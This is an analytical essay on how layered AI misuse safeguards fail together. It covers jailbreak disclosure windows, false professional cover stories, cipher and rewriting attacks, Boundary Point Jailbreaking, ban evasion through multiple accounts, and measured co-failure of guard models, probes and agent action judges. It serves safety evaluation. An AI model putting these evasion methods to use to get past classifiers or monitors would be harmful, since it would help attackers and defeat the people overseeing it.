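Attackers sometimes rush to use a flaw before it is fixed. The file that hackers used against the security company RSA in 2011 went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. If owners of private jailbreaks behave the same way, a planned repair could cause a cluster of attacks just before it takes effect.

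The comparison with software is imperfect. A software company has to wait for millions of users to install a patch, while an AI developer who hosts a model can change its safeguards for everyone at once. In the study, 58% of the antivirus signatures were still detecting attacks when Bilge and Dumitras wrote their paper. But as Anthropic acknowledges, jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws. And once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that define it, people can keep using an old copy.

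### Context that anyone can copy

Some bypasses are easy to discover. A safeguard may be more likely to allow a request from someone who claims to be a security tester, or whose earlier messages look harmless. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) studies what happens when an attacker can imitate such context. It mentions a documented hacking campaign in which the attackers split up their task and falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation.

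The paper considers dual-use tasks, in which any answer that helps a legitimate user also helps an attacker to some extent. Each possible answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for its value to the legitimate user and one for its value in the worst misuse. Γ(q) is the lowest possible average value to attackers when legitimate users get an average value of at least q. The paper proves that if an attacker can copy a legitimate user's side of the conversation exactly, no safeguard that gives legitimate users at least q on average can guarantee that attackers get less than Γ(q).

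The proof works because the safeguard receives the same conversation from both kinds of user, so it must give both the same mixture of responses. Asking more questions doesn't help if the attacker can copy those answers too. If the imitation is imperfect, the guarantee can improve only by as much as the imitated conversations differ statistically from the real ones.

Suppose a model can refuse, explain the cause of a software flaw, or write a working attack on it. In this invented example, refusing is worth 0 to everyone, the explanation is worth 0.6 to a security tester and 0.2 to an intruder, and the attack is worth 1 to the tester and 0.9 to the intruder. To give testers an average value of 0.8 and intruders as little as possible, the model should explain half the time and write the attack the other half. Intruders who copy the testers then get an average of 0.55.

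A false cover story lasts longer than an ordinary jailbreak because the developer can't block it without also refusing the professionals for whom it is true. In the sharing model, it circulates all year instead of 5% of the year. If it reached 20% of novices and worked for 90% of those, 18% of all novices would get through. It could also get past several layers at once, since refusals, classifiers and account monitoring all rely on the same conversation.

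The result describes the worst case for dual-use tasks. If a request has no legitimate purpose, the developer can refuse it without turning away legitimate users. Many attackers will also be bad at imitating a professional. The scores measure how useful an answer is, not how much harm it leads to.

The paper's remedy is a trusted credential, such as a verified role, that attackers can't freely copy and that predicts how people will use the answers. To cut the intruders' average value from 0.55 to 0.05 in the example, the credential would have to distinguish legitimate from malicious use with at least 75% accuracy, if the two were equally common. Even that might not be enough, because the credential also has to be hard to steal and its owners have to be honest.

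Anthropic chose to give up some usefulness. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it says it expects to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

### How far developers can shorten the window

A published jailbreak works until the developer learns of it and then repairs the weakness. If the developer takes 15 of the example's 18 days to notice the jailbreak and 3 to repair the weakness, halving the time to notice would prevent about 3.5 of the 8.5 successes, while halving the repair time would prevent less than one.

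*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed that developers repair defences faster by watching for new jailbreaks and adapting after seeing a few successful examples. In its tests, a language model generated many similar examples from the few observed, and the defences used them to recognise the attack. Most defences improved with more examples. The tests also included altered versions of each attack, because real attackers would change a jailbreak once it stopped working.

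An actual repair took longer. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software flaws. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The model returned on 1 July.

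The suspension immediately stopped anyone from using the jailbreak on the model, but legitimate users lost access too. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Anthropic argued that the original bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, so the case doesn't show how fast the company would fix a more dangerous one.

The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and variants could succeed more often. Even a 1% success rate could matter if it lasted. In the example, a jailbreak that still worked for 1% of the novices who tried it during the rest of the year would let through another 1.8 people. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the number of people who get useful help may be lower.

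Watching forums helps developers notice public jailbreaks sooner. In the 2023 study, a developer who followed Reddit and Discord would have found them about three weeks earlier, on average, than one who only looked at websites. Monitoring can't find jailbreaks shared in private groups, but developers who keep records of conversations can look for them in those records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable so that it can study and counter jailbreaks. These records could help it trace who had already used a jailbreak, as well as fix the weakness it exploited.

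If the finder of a jailbreak reports it only to the developer, the developer can fix it before others use it. Bounties encourage this by paying for reports. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require the finder to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks that have been fixed. Some finders publish on social media instead.

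Other developers may not respond to reports at all. Barton-Cooper reports receiving only an automated reply after sending the developer of Grok a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. It is also unclear whether non-disclosure agreements allow someone who reports a jailbreak to one company to tell other affected developers, so the jailbreak could keep working on their models after the first company fixes its own.

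Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive jailbreak reports, notify every affected developer and keep the details secret for a limited time while the developers make repairs. They point out that the CERT Coordination Center has done this for software since 1988. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction for Fable 5's cyber safeguards by letting anyone report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement and allowing finders to tell other affected companies.

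Bounties also compete with buyers. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of $5,000 to $250,000 for undisclosed software flaws, while some security firms' reward programmes paid up to $10,000. Some buyers paid in instalments that depended on the flaw remaining unpatched, which gave the seller a reason to keep it secret. If the same happens with jailbreaks, bounties will mostly attract people who would not have sold to criminals. Their reports are still valuable, because these people might otherwise publish the jailbreak, which would also give it to attackers.

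Developers who receive many reports must decide which to repair first. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a higher score to a jailbreak that attackers can easily obtain and to one that takes little skill to use, both of which are quantities in the sharing model. A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows scores zero for ease of access, but that could change overnight if it leaked. Anthropic plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

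Model updates can also break jailbreaks, but unevenly. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's combinations fell from 10 to 0. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. They also expect exact copies of public prompts to stop working, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, while the ideas behind them carry over to new prompts. An update would therefore stop people who only copy prompts, but not those who can adapt them.

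Shortening the window helps most when an attacker needs the model's help for a long time. Suppose a novice needs access for 10 days. In an 18-day window, only novices who start in the first eight days can finish, so about 3.8 succeed instead of 8.5. If the developer halves the window to nine days, none finish. If a non-expert needs weeks of help to make a biological weapon, as Anthropic expects, a fast repair could stop most such attempts, unless the attacker finds another jailbreak or moves to a less protected model. A fast repair does much less against someone who needs only a few answers, and people keep any answers they have already saved.

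## When layers work better together than multiplication predicts

Skill, learning and shared jailbreaks raise conditional bypass rates only if they help at more than one layer. If what gets an attacker past one layer makes the next one harder to bypass, the covariance between bypassing the two layers is negative, and multiplying their bypass rates overstates the risk. Safety engineers sometimes aim for this, and some features of misuse attacks could produce it by accident.

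### Layers with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programming teams work in the same way, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. In their model, teams can use different methods, such as different programming languages, and each method has its own chance of failing on each input. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance between the methods' failure chances, as it is for attackers and layers. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, this covariance can be negative. That happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

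The joint failure rate can even be zero. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that this happens when, for every input, at least one of the development methods never produces a program that fails on it. Both methods may still produce faulty programs. Similarly, layered safeguards would never fail together if, for every type of attack, at least one layer always stopped it.

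There is little evidence that layers do this by themselves. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's experimental programs and a negative one for programs from an experiment on planting errors, which Littlewood and colleagues later described as a rather contrived case. They doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. If someone could, the product rule would give a safe upper estimate of the joint failure rate.

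A more modest result is easier to use. If two methods are equally reliable on average, a pair of programs built with different methods should fail together less often than a pair built with the same method, even if their failures are still positively correlated. Equal reliability matters because, as Littlewood and colleagues warn, a second method may fail on different inputs from the first but be so much worse overall that the mixed pair is less reliable. Failing on different inputs is therefore not enough reason to add a weak classifier.

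### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to making components fail differently. In separation, designers isolate the components from shared causes of failure, for example by giving them separate power supplies or preventing the development teams from talking to each other. At best, this makes failures independent, and Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that it will fall short of that. OpenAI's separate training of Astra's biology refusals and classifiers is mostly separation.

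In forced diversity, designers build the components in different ways so that the same input affects them differently. A developer does this by combining a model trained to refuse, a filter with fixed rules and staff who review accounts. This makes a negative correlation between the layers' failures possible, but the developer doesn't know in advance where each layer will be weak.

Tailored diversity uses that knowledge, for example by pairing hardware that is most reliable in the cold with hardware that is most reliable in the heat. For layered defences, Littlewood and Strigini say that each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

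Tailoring one layer to cover another's weaknesses can conflict with keeping their development separate, because the people building one layer have to know what beats the other. Salako and Strigini argue that completely isolating teams is not always best. A manager might let two teams choose their own algorithms but forbid them to choose the same one, which could make their mistakes negatively correlated. Testing both programs on the same cases may create shared blind spots, but it can also improve each program enough to make the pair more reliable. Similarly, a team that trains a classifier on the jailbreaks that beat the model's refusals gives up some separation to cover a known weakness.

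### An example with two attack types

Suppose that half of all attacks disguise the wording of a request and the other half give a false reason for it. A model's refusals let through 2% of the disguised requests and 18% of the requests with false reasons, while a classifier lets through 18% of the disguised requests and 2% of those with false reasons. For any given attack, the two layers fail independently.

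Each layer lets through 10% of all attacks, so the product rule gives a joint bypass rate of 1%. But every attack has a 2% chance of getting through one layer and an 18% chance of getting through the other, so only 0.36% get past both, a covariance of −0.64%. The classifier lets through 3.6% of the attacks that get past the refusals, well below its overall rate of 10%, because 90% of those attacks use false reasons, which the classifier is good at stopping.

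Real attackers don't have to use the two types equally. The table compares three pairs of layers, where each layer has a marginal bypass rate of 10% when the two types are mixed equally.

| Pair of layers | Joint rate, equal mix of attacks | Joint rate if attackers use the type that works best |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite weak points | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| No weak points (10% for both types) | 1% | 1% |
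| Same weak point (18% for the same type) | 1.64% | 3.24% |

When layers have opposite weak points, attackers gain nothing by choosing one type of attack over the other, because both types are equally likely to get past all the layers. This is the main attraction of tailored diversity. If the types had different chances, attackers would use the one most likely to get past all the layers, so the developer should try to lower the highest success rate rather than the average.

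Attackers may also be able to combine a disguise with a false reason in one message. If each layer is as weak against the combination as it is against the type it handles worse, 3.24% of attempts get through, nine times as many as before.

A rare third type of attack could be worse still. Suppose it makes up 1% of the attacks in a developer's test, and each layer lets through 60% of it. The joint rate on the whole test is about 0.7%, still less than the 1.1% the product rule gives, so the layers appear to work better together than independent ones. But an attacker who uses only the third type succeeds 36% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks, so a negative correlation on the developer's mix doesn't show that the layers will do well against attackers who can change it.

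### Hiding from two filters at once

A disguise that hides a request from one filter may expose it to another. Strange spelling or encoded text can hide dangerous words from a content filter, but a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, could catch it. An attacker who writes normally to avoid the perplexity filter makes the request's meaning easier for the content filter to detect.

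This argument is plausible, but a jailbreak failing at a second layer isn't enough evidence for it, because the jailbreak might neither help nor hurt the attacker there. To show a real conflict, a developer would have to find that a layer stops disguised requests more often than the same requests without the disguise. In one measured pairing, a rule-based filter and a model acting as a judge failed nearly independently. That is much better than failing together, but it doesn't mean that beating one made the other harder to beat.

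In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. Most almost never got past it, although many came from bounty participants and expert red-teamers. So jailbreaks often fail to transfer, but a few did well against the classifier, and a serious attacker would use those.

### The jailbreak tax

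A disguise can also spoil the answer. A model that has to decode a message, play a character and solve a difficult problem at the same time may do the last of these badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Because it is hard to grade answers to dangerous questions, they took questions in biology and mathematics with known answers and made models refuse them, for instance by training the models to decline or by rewording sums to be about bombs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

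(accuracy without refusals − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusals.

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answered, so it is a conditional rate. It measures how often an attacker who gets past the refusals receives a correct answer.

Some of the eight jailbreak methods cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, while others barely reduced it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a method succeeded and how much accuracy was lost, which suggests that better disguises don't always spoil the answers more. The loss stayed about as high for larger models, up to a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

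Newer results contradict the finding about model size. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. These figures assume the attacker uses the best of ten ways to ask each question. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and in a sample of transcripts the stronger models decoded ciphers that Haiku could not. Nikolić and colleagues' most damaging methods had another model rewrite the request, which may lose information that no target model can recover. That difference might explain part of the disagreement.

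The jailbreak tax hasn't disappeared. Across the Claude models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a few of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. Small losses also compound. If an attacker needs ten correct answers and errors are independent, a 7.7% loss on each answer cuts the chance of getting all ten right by 55%. The attacker can recover some of this by asking again and comparing the answers.

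The strongest attack in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that Xander Davies and colleagues published in 2026. It automatically searches for a string of text that makes the classifier miss the request that follows. It got past the classifier in 92% to 100% of tests on the three models that Anthropic protects in this way, and it reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. The strings that got past the classifier most often did no more damage to the answers than the others. Some complicated ciphers also got past the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

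An attacker would choose the method with high evasion and low loss, so an average over 28 methods is no better a guide here than an average over attack types. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on the jailbreak tax. Their study covers only one developer's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. But the tax would have to be very large to make up for the errors in the product rule. If the rule understates the joint rate tenfold, the tax would have to be 90% to cancel the error. In the example with 1,000 attackers, a 7.7% tax would lower the number expected to get past all three layers with a usable answer from 5.5 to 5.1.

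### Persistence and account bans

Repeated attempts help an attacker get past refusals and classifiers, but they also leave more evidence for the staff and software that look for abuse.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance of succeeding first is

q / (q + (1 − q) × b).

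An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed eventually without bans. If 2% of failures lead to a ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned falls to 20%, and if 10% do, it falls to 5%. For a more skilled attacker with a 20% chance per attempt, those chances are 93% and 71%.

Bans therefore greatly reduce the total number of successes, an effect that multiplying two separately measured rates could miss. But they do so mainly by stopping weak attackers. The skilled attacker is about five times as likely to succeed as the weak one when 2% of failures lead to a ban, and 15 times as likely when 10% do. Monitoring can thus offset the advantage of persistence while making the attackers who get through more skilled on average.

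Attackers can avoid some of this conflict. In the first case, using five accounts raises the weak attacker's chance from 20% to 67% if the developer doesn't link them. Attackers can also practise on a model that nobody monitors and bring only the finished jailbreak to the target. A search like Boundary Point Jailbreaking tests many candidates, which should give the developer many chances to detect it, but someone else can use the resulting string from a new account. The conflict is strongest when the developer keeps records, connects related accounts and acts before the attacker succeeds.

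### Specialists and teams

The argument from skill assumes that attackers who do well at one layer also do well at the next. But people have limited time to learn, and someone who has spent years tricking chatbots may never have worked in a laboratory. If attackers specialise, those who get past the safeguards may be worse than average at the work that follows.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attackers are jailbreak specialists with a 40% chance of getting past the model's safeguards and a 0.5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. Another 50 are biologists with those two chances reversed, and the remaining 900 have a 0.5% chance at each. Multiplying the average chances for the two layers predicts that 0.61 people would succeed at both, but the correct expected number is 0.22, so multiplication overstates the risk almost threefold.

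Even a little cooperation reverses this. If three of the jailbreak specialists team up with one biologist apiece, and every pair has a 40% chance at each step, the expected number of successes rises to 0.69, and the product rule slightly understates the risk. A shared jailbreak raises the risk more, because if ten of the biologists obtain one that works 90% of the time, they alone account for 3.6 expected successes.

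Panfilov and colleagues found only modest evidence that skills are specialised, and they studied AI models, not people. Specialisation is more plausible for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where getting around a classifier and breaking into a network probably take similar thinking.

AI assistance weakens the claim at both steps. Someone with little talent for writing prompts can have a capable model write the attacks. Getting past the safeguards then gives the attacker help with the next step, which is what the safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak specialist who gets good laboratory advice from the model has a better chance than the 0.5% they started with, so the two steps are dependent even if the underlying skills are unrelated. The jailbreak tax limits how good the advice is, especially on long tasks, but it shrinks as models improve.

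### Whether capable attackers need the model

Another objection is that skilled people do get through more often, but this matters little because someone able to get past every layer may already know enough to cause the harm without the model. In that case, the joint bypass rate is correct but overstates how much harm the model adds.

To include this effect in the example with 1,000 attackers, suppose that getting through raises a novice's chance of causing harm by 10 percentage points, a skilled attacker's by 5 and an expert's by 1. The 5.5 people who get past all three layers then cause 0.07 additional harmful events on average. The product rule, applied with the average benefit across all 1,000 attackers, gives 0.0011. The understatement falls from a factor of about 470 to about 60. Even if experts gained nothing from the model, the skilled attackers alone would cause about 18 times as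 much additional harm as the product rule gives.

This objection is hard to combine with the claim about specialists. People who are good at jailbreaks but know little about biology need the model's help badly, while those who know enough biology not to need it are not so specialised. Both effects can exist in the same population, but a developer that relies more on one can rely less on the other.

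Experts may also gain more than the objection assumes. A model as good at cyberattacks as Astra could save an expert a lot of time and let one person attack many more targets.

The objection is sometimes that capable people seldom want to cause harm. Many people who find jailbreaks do report them to developers, but this is weak evidence about everyone else, because people with bad intentions have good reason not to come forward. Intent is also a property of the attackers, not of the layers. If only one of the ten experts in the example is malicious and novices replace the other nine, the number of attackers who get past every layer falls from 5.5 to 0.9. The product rule's estimate also falls, and it is still about 240 times too low.

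The harmless experts may also matter. If one of them publishes a jailbreak, malicious people who lack the expert's skill can use it. AI models that write jailbreaks could have a similar effect, because an attacker would no longer need a skilled person willing to help.

### When the total effect is positive, nil or negative

The conflicts between an attacker's aims act on individuals, while differences in skill act on the population. Salako and Strigini's model of software teams has room for both kinds of effect, because the two programs can fail dependently even on a single known input. The same approach works for attackers. Let c(s) be the difference between the chance that an attacker with skill s gets past both layers and the product θA(s) × θB(s). Then

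joint bypass rate = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB) + average of c(s).

As before, the covariance is the effect of differences in skill. The last term is negative if beating layer A makes layer B harder for the same attacker, and positive if the attacker learns something useful or can reuse the jailbreak. The product rule understates the risk when the sum of these two terms is positive, and overstates it when the sum is negative.

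A strong enough group of experts makes the sum positive however much the layers conflict. In the example with 1,000 attackers, each of the ten experts has an 80% chance of getting past each layer. Two events that each happen 80% of the time must happen together at least 60% of the time. So even if the first two layers conflict as much as possible and stop everyone else, an average of six experts get past both. That is about 12 times the product rule's estimate. If the experts' chance at each layer were below 50%, a conflict could in principle stop all of them from getting past both.

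Refusals and classifiers that guard the same conversation are the pair most likely to have a positive sum, because the same skills, the same feedback and sometimes the same jailbreak help an attacker get past both. The sum is zero if every attacker has the same chance of getting past one layer, whether or not they got past the other, or if positive and negative effects cancel. For a lone attacker, the sum for getting past a chatbot's safeguards and doing laboratory work might be close to zero if the model's advice doesn't help in the laboratory.

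Layers work better together than multiplication predicts only when people who do well at one layer tend to do badly at the next, or when the methods that beat one layer make the other harder to beat. Attackers must also be unable to get around this by combining methods, working together or borrowing a jailbreak. Tailored layers could meet these conditions for the attack types the developer knows about, until someone finds a type that both layers miss.

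## Measuring how often safeguards fail together

Researchers have to measure a particular set of safeguards to know whether its joint bypass rate is above or below the product of the layers' rates, and they have only recently begun doing this for AI systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two chatbots. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Both studies counted the requests or actions that several safeguards missed. Neither compared attackers of different skill, so the results are direct evidence about whether layers share weak points but only indirect evidence about selection.

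### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The obvious experiment is to attack two safeguards separately and compare which harmful requests get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the term behaviour-level co-vulnerability for the overlap, meaning the requests an attacker can get past both safeguards when free to write a new prompt for each.

In a deployed system, one prompt usually has to get past every layer. Prompt-level co-failure is the rate at which two safeguards fail on the same input, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula for the joint rate describes it. The assembled-stack residual is the share of requests that an attacker can get through the whole system by attacking it directly, which is the failure rate a developer faces.

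None of these quantities implies another. Suppose a filter flags odd-looking text and a classifier flags dangerous meaning. An attacker gets a request past the filter by writing plainly and past the classifier by using a cipher. Co-vulnerability is complete because the request can get past each safeguard, but co-failure is zero because neither prompt gets past both. Conversely, two safeguards might respond identically to every prompt, yet separate automated attacks on them would still break somewhat different requests because the attacks involve chance.

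The assembled stack can perform differently than expected from attacking each layer separately or from trying prompts tailored to one layer on the others. One safeguard may reword the prompt or change the model's instructions, so the next receives input it never received when tested alone. The attacker can also search for a single prompt that gets past every layer at once. Such a prompt may exist even if every prompt tailored to one layer fails against the others, and it may not exist even if each layer can be bypassed separately.

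### Seven safeguards and two kinds of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak refusals. They chose it deliberately, because nobody can study how safeguards fail together if they never fail. The seven safeguards were:

- a filter that flags text the model finds improbable
- a simpler statistical check for odd text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer of the network and one in the middle
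- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer of whichever kind is in the majority

The experiment used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An automated search wrote a prompt for each request and each safeguard by recombining stock sentences over 30 generations, and the search ran three times with different random seeds. Searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the model without safeguards, so the attacker was roughly in the position of someone who has passed the first layer. A repeat of the experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses far more often.

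An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful. The grader was a model trained to refuse, and it declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points, so Alotaibi and Ahmed sent them to a second grader. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, and found 494 harmful, compared with the graders' 402. The true success rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

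The table gives results for Vicuna. The first three columns show how often a safeguard blocked a prompt, and the last two show how often the attacker got a harmful answer.

| | Blocks plain requests | Blocks requests with a fixed odd suffix | Blocks prompts from the search | Success of the search | Success of a rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | | | | 74% | 22% |
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
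| Middle probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |

A bypass rate for one of these layers means little unless we know which attack produced it. The improbable-text filter stopped every prompt with the suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the search. The middle probe caught most plain requests, but the search moved every prompt's score into the range the probe classifies as harmless.

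Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attack in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request. It got past the guard model, which had seemed to be the one strong layer, in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the search. It did so with about a thirtieth of the search's budget, although it was much weaker than the search against the bare model. The guard recognises the sentences that the search wraps around a request as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting model changes the request itself until it seems harmless.

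Dividing the guarded success rate by the unguarded one gives a rough conditional bypass rate for the guard. It is 4% for the search (3 of every 74) and 86% for the rewriting model (19 of every 22). The second figure is probably too high, because attacks on the guard got extra search time. Still, a developer who tested only with the search would think the guard stops nearly every attack that beats the model, even though it would stop few of those that use rewritten requests.

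### Agreement between two runs of the same attack

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between the two lists of broken requests. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weak points.

They then attacked the model three times without safeguards and compared those runs with each other. The correlations were 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66, an average of 0.62. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, while the three control correlations spanned a range of 0.094. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from that of running the same attack twice on the unprotected model.

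The safeguards failed together mainly because the model gives in to some harmful requests more easily than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated each request's difficulty from how often the model complied with no safeguards in place. Allowing for difficulty cut the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% drop. By a second statistical method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2, allowing for difficulty removed only 34%, so the share depends on the target model. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs, where inputs vary in difficulty as requests do here.

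Differences in request difficulty raise the joint bypass rate as much as any other cause would, but they also make the conditional rate depend on the mix of requests tested. In an invented example, half of the requests are easy and get past each of two layers 50% of the time, while the hard half get past each layer 2% of the time, independently for any one request. Over all requests, each layer lets through 26%. Multiplying those rates predicts that 6.8% of requests get past both layers, but 12.5% do, and the conditional rate at the second layer is 48%. For the hard requests alone, the conditional rate is 2%. A test that mixes mild requests with detailed weapons questions can therefore report a high conditional rate that doesn't apply to the weapons questions.

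Differences in request difficulty can also look like differences in attacker skill. If testers choose their own requests, those who get past the first layer may have picked easy requests that get past the second layer too. Giving every tester the same requests rules this out.

Low correlations can also mislead. Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but the guard blocked almost everything, so its results had little variation to correlate.

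Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. Two safeguards blocked none and passed on the model's answers, so their results matched each other's and the unprotected model's exactly. Two more did almost the same. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed against the model anyway. Its 64% block rate gives almost no information about its conditional bypass rate, which was close to 100% among the prompts that succeeded against the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the unprotected model on the same prompts to expose such layers.

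### Attacking the whole stack

Attackers got past the full seven-layer stack on 2.3% of requests. The overlap between failures in the separate tests had predicted 1.7%, and the guard alone let through 3.0%. There were too few failures to tell these figures apart, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard and attacked the other six layers together.

| | Overlap of separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack | Strongest single layer |
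|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Six layers, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Four pairs of layers, Vicuna | 59% to 67% | 66% to 76% | 65% to 73% |

The overlap was below the measured rate in every comparison with enough failures to show a difference. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. All six layers together did about 7 percentage points better than the strongest single layer on Vicuna, but no better on Llama-2.

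Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, which testing each layer alone can't reveal. Their results on harmless prompts support this, since the full seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no layer refused alone.

However, chance could explain much of the gap for harmful requests. With a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, two runs against the bare model would both succeed on about 67% of requests (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). That 7-point gap is as large as the gaps for the pairs, even though the bare model has no layers to interact. The overlap counts a request as safe if any one search failed by chance, so it overstates safety more with each layer added. Whatever causes the gap, a developer has to attack the assembled stack to learn how much gets through.

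Multiplying the six success rates on Vicuna gives 14%, about a quarter of the measured 57%. But each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so the product counts them six times. Counting them once gives about 64%, slightly above the measured rate. Most of the six layers stopped so little that the dependence between them hardly mattered, so these results do not show how far the product rule can be wrong for strong safeguards.

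### Judges and rules that check an agent's actions

An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so some developers check each action before it runs. Yang tested five such checks on 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check is a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four are language models that judge each action. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

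| Checks | Share missed by each | Product rule | Share missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Four judges | 1.4% to 17.0% | 0.003% | 0.9% |

One Claude judge missed 49% of the actions that the other missed, almost five times its overall miss rate. Multiplying the four judges' individual miss rates underestimates how often all four miss the same action by a factor of about 330. All four missed only five actions, so the true factor could be between roughly 100 and 800.

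The rules and the judge missed together at a rate close to the product of their separate miss rates, but Yang doesn't claim they are independent. Before testing, Yang decided to call a pair independent only if a miss by one check changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the rule pairs met that standard. For one pair, the data were compatible with odds from about half to 2.3 times as high.

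The result may also overstate how well the rules work, because their developers had used some of the actions to tune or patch them. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions on a set covering cloud accounts and similar systems, which they weren't written for, compared with about 6% on the rest. An attacker who can read the rules could word an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

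Judges from different companies were not much more diverse in what they missed than judges from the same company. Yang added a DeepSeek judge and found that its misses coincided with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as often as the Anthropic judges' misses coincided with each other. The difficulty of the actions explains part of this overlap, but Yang's estimates of how much ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. Yang concludes that the data aren't enough to determine the share.

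### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang summarises each combination by the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of actions. If P is the share that all the checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

n = ln P / ln g.

For the two Claude judges, P is 5.2% and g is 10.5%, so n is 2.96 / 2.25, and the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The rules and one judge are equivalent to 2.06 independent layers, and the four judges to 1.8. In the example with 1,000 attackers, each of the three layers lets through 2.27% and all three together let through 0.55%, so they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent layers.

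The lowest possible value of n can be above 1. If one layer misses 1% and another misses 50%, then g is 7.1%. Even if the second layer catches nothing that the first misses, P is 1% and n is 1.74. Yang therefore publishes the minimum next to each value, and sometimes rescales n so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every check missed most cases, the rule pairs scored only 0.43 to 0.49 on that scale, and the judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19.

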